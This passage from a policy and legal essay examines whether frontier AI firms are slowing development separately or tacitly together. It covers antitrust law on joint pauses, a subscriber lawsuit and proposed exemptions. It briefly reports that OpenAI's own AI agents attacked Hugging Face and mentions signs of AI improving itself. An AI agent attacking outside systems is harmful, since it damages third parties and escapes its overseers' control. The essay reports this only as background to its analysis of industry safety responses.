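The firms also received the same bad news. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reported less severe incidents of its own, and in September Amodei urged every company to act as if the attack had happened to it. Firms that all learn the technology is more dangerous than they thought may slow down together, even if none is responding to the others. Cockburn and Henderson had the same problem when studying drug companies, and had to account for scientific advances that attracted every firm at once. There are too few AI firms and pauses to make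 a similar correction here.

Shared alarm could still help the firms coordinate later. If the same incidents have led each of them to believe that the risk of disaster is high, they may have moved from the prisoner's dilemma to the stag hunt. Their separate reactions would then have made mutual restraint easier without any firm intending it.

Altman's promise of evaluators is the clearest case of one firm responding to another. It came within a day and on the same terms, but it concerned monitoring, and OpenAI delivered later and gave less access. A firm might also copy a safety practice simply because staff like it. Amodei describes asking recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the companies they had turned down. After a few did, he writes, those companies became much more interested in the practice. If a practice attracts enough staff to be worth adopting,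 a firm will adopt it without expecting any restraint in return.

Google's conduct is evidence against a coordinated slowdown by all three leading firms. Hassabis supported the September essay, but Google kept releasing frontier models, and Google executive Logan Kilpatrick said in September that the company was seeing early signs of AI improving itself. Anthropic would have ended its delay in November if it had been following a trigger strategy and had treated these releases as a defection. It did not end the delay, but it may have judged that the releases came from older training runs and were not evidence of Google's current pace.

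The view that talk of slowing down serves other purposes is based on its timing and on who would benefit. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, and the second essay appeared eleven days later. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent that morning. Tech Trenches takes this as a sign that investors did not see the delay as a cost, but acknowledges that a stock index was adding Anthropic that day, which forced some funds to buy shares.

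Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that rules aimed at firms with large legal teams would end up being written by those firms and would shut out newcomers. Under a waiting period for frontier models, followers could catch up while the leaders waited, but they would face the same wait, and the cost of complying with it, once they reached the frontier.

Anthropic's own lobbying has also been mixed. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that a federal law should set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas, which would expose Anthropic to more regulation. But according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a draft bill the company had shared with Congress would have overridden much state law.

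The same article reports an exchange between Amodei and Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic's lobbying. Calvin's evidence that Anthropic is racing includes its deals for $500 billion of computing power, its heavy spending on automating AI research, and its withdrawal of an old pledge to pause. Amodei replies by listing decisions that cost the company money, such as delaying Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that these decisions were costly but thinks circumstances forced some of them. Both lists can be accurate, since a company may give up some revenue for safety and still invest heavily to stay ahead.

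Empty talk explains the firms' statements better than their pauses. The statements often promised action only if every rival joined, and a firm risks little by making such an offer when at least one rival will probably refuse. Empty talk does not explain why OpenAI stopped training and shelved a model, or why Anthropic gave up months of a lead with Mythos. A firm may also pause for safety reasons and then publicize the pause to impress investors, so evidence of one motive does not rule out the other.

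The record therefore best supports separate reactions, particularly at OpenAI, though Anthropic's autumn delay fits all three readings. Release dates can't show which reading is right, because releases lag behind training. Better evidence would be the dates when firms start and stop large training runs, confirmed by evaluators, together with what each firm knew about its rivals at the time. If OpenAI or Google postponed a run after learning of Anthropic's delay, without an incident of its own, mutual restraint would become much more plausible. Anthropic's decision in January will be another test. If it starts training early because a rival has moved ahead, that would match what a trigger strategy predicts. If it extends the delay only because its security work is unfinished, that would better fit separate reactions.

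## Antitrust law and the line between tacit restraint and agreement

American antitrust law allows AI firms to slow down separately or in response to one another, but it may forbid them from agreeing to slow down, even if the industry ends up moving at the same pace in all three cases.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans every "contract, combination … or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". One firm acting alone cannot violate it, so whoever brings a case must prove an agreement. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) notes that courts have refused to treat tacit coordination as an agreement, and cites the Supreme Court's decision in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007). Customers had accused regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories. The Court rejected the complaint because each company had its own reasons to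 stay out, and the customers had alleged no facts that pointed to an agreement.

Tacit restraint may cost customers as much as a cartel would. But it is harder to prohibit, because a judge can order firms to stop meeting but cannot sensibly order them to ignore what their rivals do.

Plaintiffs rarely find a signed agreement, so they look for indirect evidence, such as meetings between rivals or a decision that would have cost a firm money unless the others did the same. Tacit restraint can produce the same evidence, so a slowdown with an obvious cause inside the firm is the easiest to defend. OpenAI can point to its own agents' attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic said no incident had caused its autumn delay, so it would have to rely on its wish to improve its security.

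### How courts judge an agreement

Courts condemn some agreements, such as those between competitors to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output, *per se*, which means without considering any justification. They judge most others under the *rule of reason*, which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. A joint pause risks *per se* condemnation because the firms would be agreeing not to develop or release products. Holland & Knight, a law firm, advises that a court would view a promise to slow down together very differently from a joint investment in safety research that leaves each firm to set its own timetable.

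The firms could argue for the rule of reason. Felstead notes that courts sometimes avoid per se treatment when they have little experience with a type of arrangement, or when an industry could not offer its product without some agreement between competitors. Sports leagues are the standard example, because teams must agree on the rules before they can play.

Even then, a court might not accept safety as a benefit. The National Society of Professional Engineers banned its members from bidding against one another on price, and argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition produces better results, so a defendant can hardly argue that competition is too dangerous for its industry.

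A better argument for the AI firms is that preventing a catastrophe protects competition. If a disaster ended every firm's profits, no market would remain, so a joint pause that prevented it would keep the product available, much as common rules do in sport. The firms would still have to show that the danger was real and that pausing together reduced it, and nobody can measure the danger or the effect of a joint pause with much confidence. Felstead sees some merit in treating frontier AI differently because the risks fall largely on people who buy nothing from the firms. That is a strong reason for public policy, but it carries less weight under the engineers' precedent because harm to outsiders is not harm to competition.

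Losing an antitrust case may cost the firms less than their caution suggests. Private plaintiffs who win normally collect three times their loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 million subscribers each paid $240 a year, and that a year's joint slowdown made the service worth 5 percent less to them. They would lose $12 each, or $120 million in total, and the firms would owe $360 million, about half a percent of OpenAI's annual revenue. Business customers and state attorneys general could bring further cases, and the Justice Department can prosecute antitrust crimes. Still, a firm that believed it faced a serious chance of disaster would have reason to accept a risk of this size.

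### Public statements and invitations

A chief executive who announces a delay has not agreed to anything. Inviting rivals to delay too is riskier, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against an invitation even if nobody accepts it. Its authority comes from Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair methods of competition.

In 2006 the FTC brought such a case against Valassis, one of two American publishers of the coupon booklets inserted in newspapers. Valassis had publicly announced a trigger strategy on a call with stock analysts, describing how it would raise its prices and saying it would return to the price war if its rival kept pursuing its customers. Valassis settled and promised not to issue such invitations again.

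Anthropic's offer in June to slow down if its rivals verifiably did the same has a similar form, but its stated purpose is different, and much of the surrounding argument addressed governments. The Supreme Court has recognized since 1961 that firms may lobby together for a law even if it would restrict competition. An AI firm therefore takes less antitrust risk when it asks Congress to slow everyone down than when it tells rivals on what terms it would slow down with them.

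European law reaches further because Article 101 of the EU's main treaty covers "concerted practices" as well as agreements. Contact that reduces uncertainty about a rival's plans can be enough for a violation. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports that a senior European Commission official said in March that the Commission need not show a formal agreement in cases involving pricing algorithms. Firms may still observe their rivals and adapt independently. The car-emissions case shows that the Commission will punish collusion over technology as well as price.

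The EU treaty does allow agreements that promote technical or economic progress and give consumers a fair share of the benefit. Joint safety research could qualify more easily than a joint pause, because a pause delays the technology. Felstead also points out that the EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce their risks. A common legal minimum raises standards without an agreement between firms.

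### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in Northern California, seeking to represent all paying subscribers in the country. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the firms agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of the subscriptions. They say the agreement took shape mainly on 12 September, when the heads of the other three firms publicly endorsed Amodei's essay within hours of its publication. As evidence that it began earlier, they cite the July statement in which AI employees described the pressure not to slow down alone.

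The plaintiffs object to what they call a shortcut, in which the firms "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". They do not object to a firm that slows down by its own decision, and they accept that the firms may ask the government for regulation or even an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI could kill everyone if private agreements between these companies controlled its safety.

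The public statements alone look like weak evidence of an agreement, because they endorsed slower development in general terms, with no common date, speed or limit. Private contact would help the plaintiffs more. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said in September that the company had been working on AI risks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Those talks would make the plaintiffs' case much stronger if they covered training schedules, but would help little if they covered only safety methods.

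The plaintiffs would also have to show that the alleged agreement harmed them. All three leading firms kept releasing models through the autumn, so a court would have to estimate how good the subscriptions would have been without the agreement. That is as hard as estimating when carmakers would otherwise have installed cleaner exhaust systems.

By December the case was still at an early stage. SpaceXAI had tried to separate itself from the other defendants and take its dispute to private arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in late October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported on 16 November that the judge had refused to let it separate. That ruling does not settle whether the firms made an agreement.

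### Which kinds of cooperation are risky

Safety cooperation ranges from exchanging warnings about a security flaw to jointly pausing work. Felstead sorts joint pauses using a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023, in which evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the other developers, who stop work on similar models. The developers investigate the danger and resume work only after meeting set safety thresholds.

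The firms' legal exposure depends on what leads them to stop. The table includes four possibilities: voluntary restraint under public pressure, a contract with one another, separate contracts with the same auditor, and a legal requirement. The ratings for other kinds of cooperation are inferences from Felstead's analysis and from Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, which separates technical information from information about output and plans.

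| Form of cooperation | Exposure in the US | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pause required by law | None | The firms are obeying a law |
| Voluntary pause by one firm | Low | There is no agreement |
| Warnings about attacks and security flaws | Low | They reveal little about prices, output or plans |
| Tests of each other's released models | Low | Each firm still decides what to release |
| Disclosure to an outside evaluator | Low | Each firm decides alone how to act on the findings |
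| Common safety standards | Low to medium | The rule of reason usually applies, but a standard can delay releases or exclude rivals |
| Tests of each other's unreleased models | Medium | Each firm learns about its rival's next product |
| Shared auditor whose findings about one firm oblige the others to pause | Medium to high | One firm's failed test reduces another firm's output |
| Contract to pause together | High | A court may treat it as a restriction on output |

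OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models that were already public. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that fear of regulators may have been one reason for this limit.

A single policy can involve both unilateral restraint and agreement. In its charter, OpenAI promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI first, it will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but it could hardly assist a rival without the rival's consent, and Felstead argues that the resulting arrangement might count as an agreement to restrict output.

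Existing statutes protect some cooperation but not a joint pause. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that courts will judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason, and it can limit damages to the actual loss, which would be $120 million instead of $360 million in the earlier example. But it excludes agreements to restrict output. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts exchanges of information about cyber threats from antitrust law. Felstead proposes extending the research act to pauses with a clear safety trigger, a time limit and outside review, and adding AI risks to the cybersecurity act.

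### Should Congress grant an exemption?

In his September essay, Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin. The two positions are partly compatible because they concern different work. Outside evaluators and safety tests need no exemption. Amodei's second step would also have firms limit how much computing power they use for training, or how far they let AI improve AI. Of these measures, antitrust law is most likely to forbid an agreement on those limits.

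The main objection to an exemption is that it would protect the largest firms. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Costly rules can keep newcomers out, while an exemption lets the established firms coordinate. In repeated games, a small group of firms protected from new entrants can more easily refrain from competing, on price as well as on the pace of development. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption, because they could use it to collude and stifle competition. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports similar doubts among smaller technology companies.

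The scope of the request is also in dispute. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown, which is much more than permission for certain conversations. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, though they too propose a way to structure safety talks.

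Other critics think an exemption is unnecessary. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said that the law does not prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety and security. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, said that existing laws already cover dangerous products. Neither argument shows that firms could lawfully agree on a slower pace. Kanter also said that AI firms do not need to coordinate to make safe products. That would be wrong if, as in the stag hunt, a firm that slows down alone loses its market without removing the danger.

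Agency guidance has wider support. On 17 September Stanley Woodward, the Justice Department official in charge of antitrust, said that the administration was considering an update to its 2014 guidance on sharing cybersecurity information, and that no frontier firm had yet asked for a meeting. The Justice Department and the FTC had already opened a public inquiry into new guidelines on cooperation between competitors, to replace those they withdrew in December 2024. Ferguson had dissented from the withdrawal, so his opposition to an exemption need not extend to guidance.

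Most of the antitrust experts who contributed in November to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also preferred guidance to an exemption. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells firms how it would view a specific plan. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another objected to letting agencies accept less competition in exchange for safety at all, arguing that they have no expertise in safety and might go on to do the same for other social goals. The group was small and selected, but its members disagree about much else in antitrust.

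Guidance describes what the federal agencies will tolerate. A court may find it persuasive, but it does not bind private plaintiffs or the states. The subscribers could have brought their lawsuit even if the Justice Department had approved of everything the firms did.

### What the law does to the strategy

Firms that hold back need a shared idea of what restraint means, a way to observe one another, and a credible response to defection. American law affects these requirements very differently.

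The response to a defection is the easiest part of tacit restraint to keep lawful, because a firm that punishes a rival by racing is competing and needs nobody's permission. But firms cannot safely agree in advance on when the group will race or what a defector must pay. This limit matters because lasting cartels often depended on arrangements such as compensation, which are milder than a full return to competition. If racing risks a disaster, firms have even more reason to want a milder punishment.

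Outsiders can observe the firms if each firm decides on its own to let them in, as Anthropic did with METR. An agreement among the firms to inspect one another is riskier under antitrust law. Felstead calls the problem a "quagmire" because the commitments, notices, verification and penalties that make a pause more likely to work also help a plaintiff prove an agreement.

Antitrust law probably hinders tacit restraint most by making it hard for firms to form a shared idea of what restraint means. The pace of AI development has no obvious stopping point, and the firms cannot meet to choose one without legal risk. In laboratory markets, talking increased restraint most in groups of four, which rarely showed restraint without it. Public essays can replace some discussion between firms, but they omit the details a firm would need to know whether a rival had defected.

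Government-backed verification could supply much of what is missing. Suppose a law required firms to report their large training runs to a regulator every month, and the regulator published enough to show each firm's pace. Under the earlier assumptions, rivals that notice a secret run only when its model is released need four and a half months to respond. If a report reveals the run after one month, they can start their own run immediately and release their model only a month after the defector's.

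The earlier price-competition formula gives the size of the effect, again with a weight of 0.95 on next year's profit if the rivalry is sure to continue. With the reports, three firms could sustain restraint unless they thought there was at least an even chance that the contest would be decided within about two months. Without the reports, that limit is eight months. For five firms, the reports lower the limit from about fifteen months to about three. As before, the formula ignores the prize for winning and assumes that rivals have the chips ready to respond.

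The government would have to require these reports by law. Official encouragement is not enough, since the Justice Department sued the American carmakers over cooperation that the government had encouraged. The voluntary White House accord does not give the firms the protection of a legal duty either. A statute could also set the pace directly. Amodei wants Congress to make firms wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new model for further research. The wait would be lawful because Congress had imposed it, and each firm would know that its American rivals were under the same rule.

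Such a system would replace part of tacit coordination with regulation, but published figures on training could also show firms how much computing capacity their rivals had left to serve customers. That would make it easier for firms to limit supply and keep prices high. A regulator could reduce this risk by publishing only what rivals need to judge the pace of frontier training and keeping data on prices, customers and spare capacity confidential.
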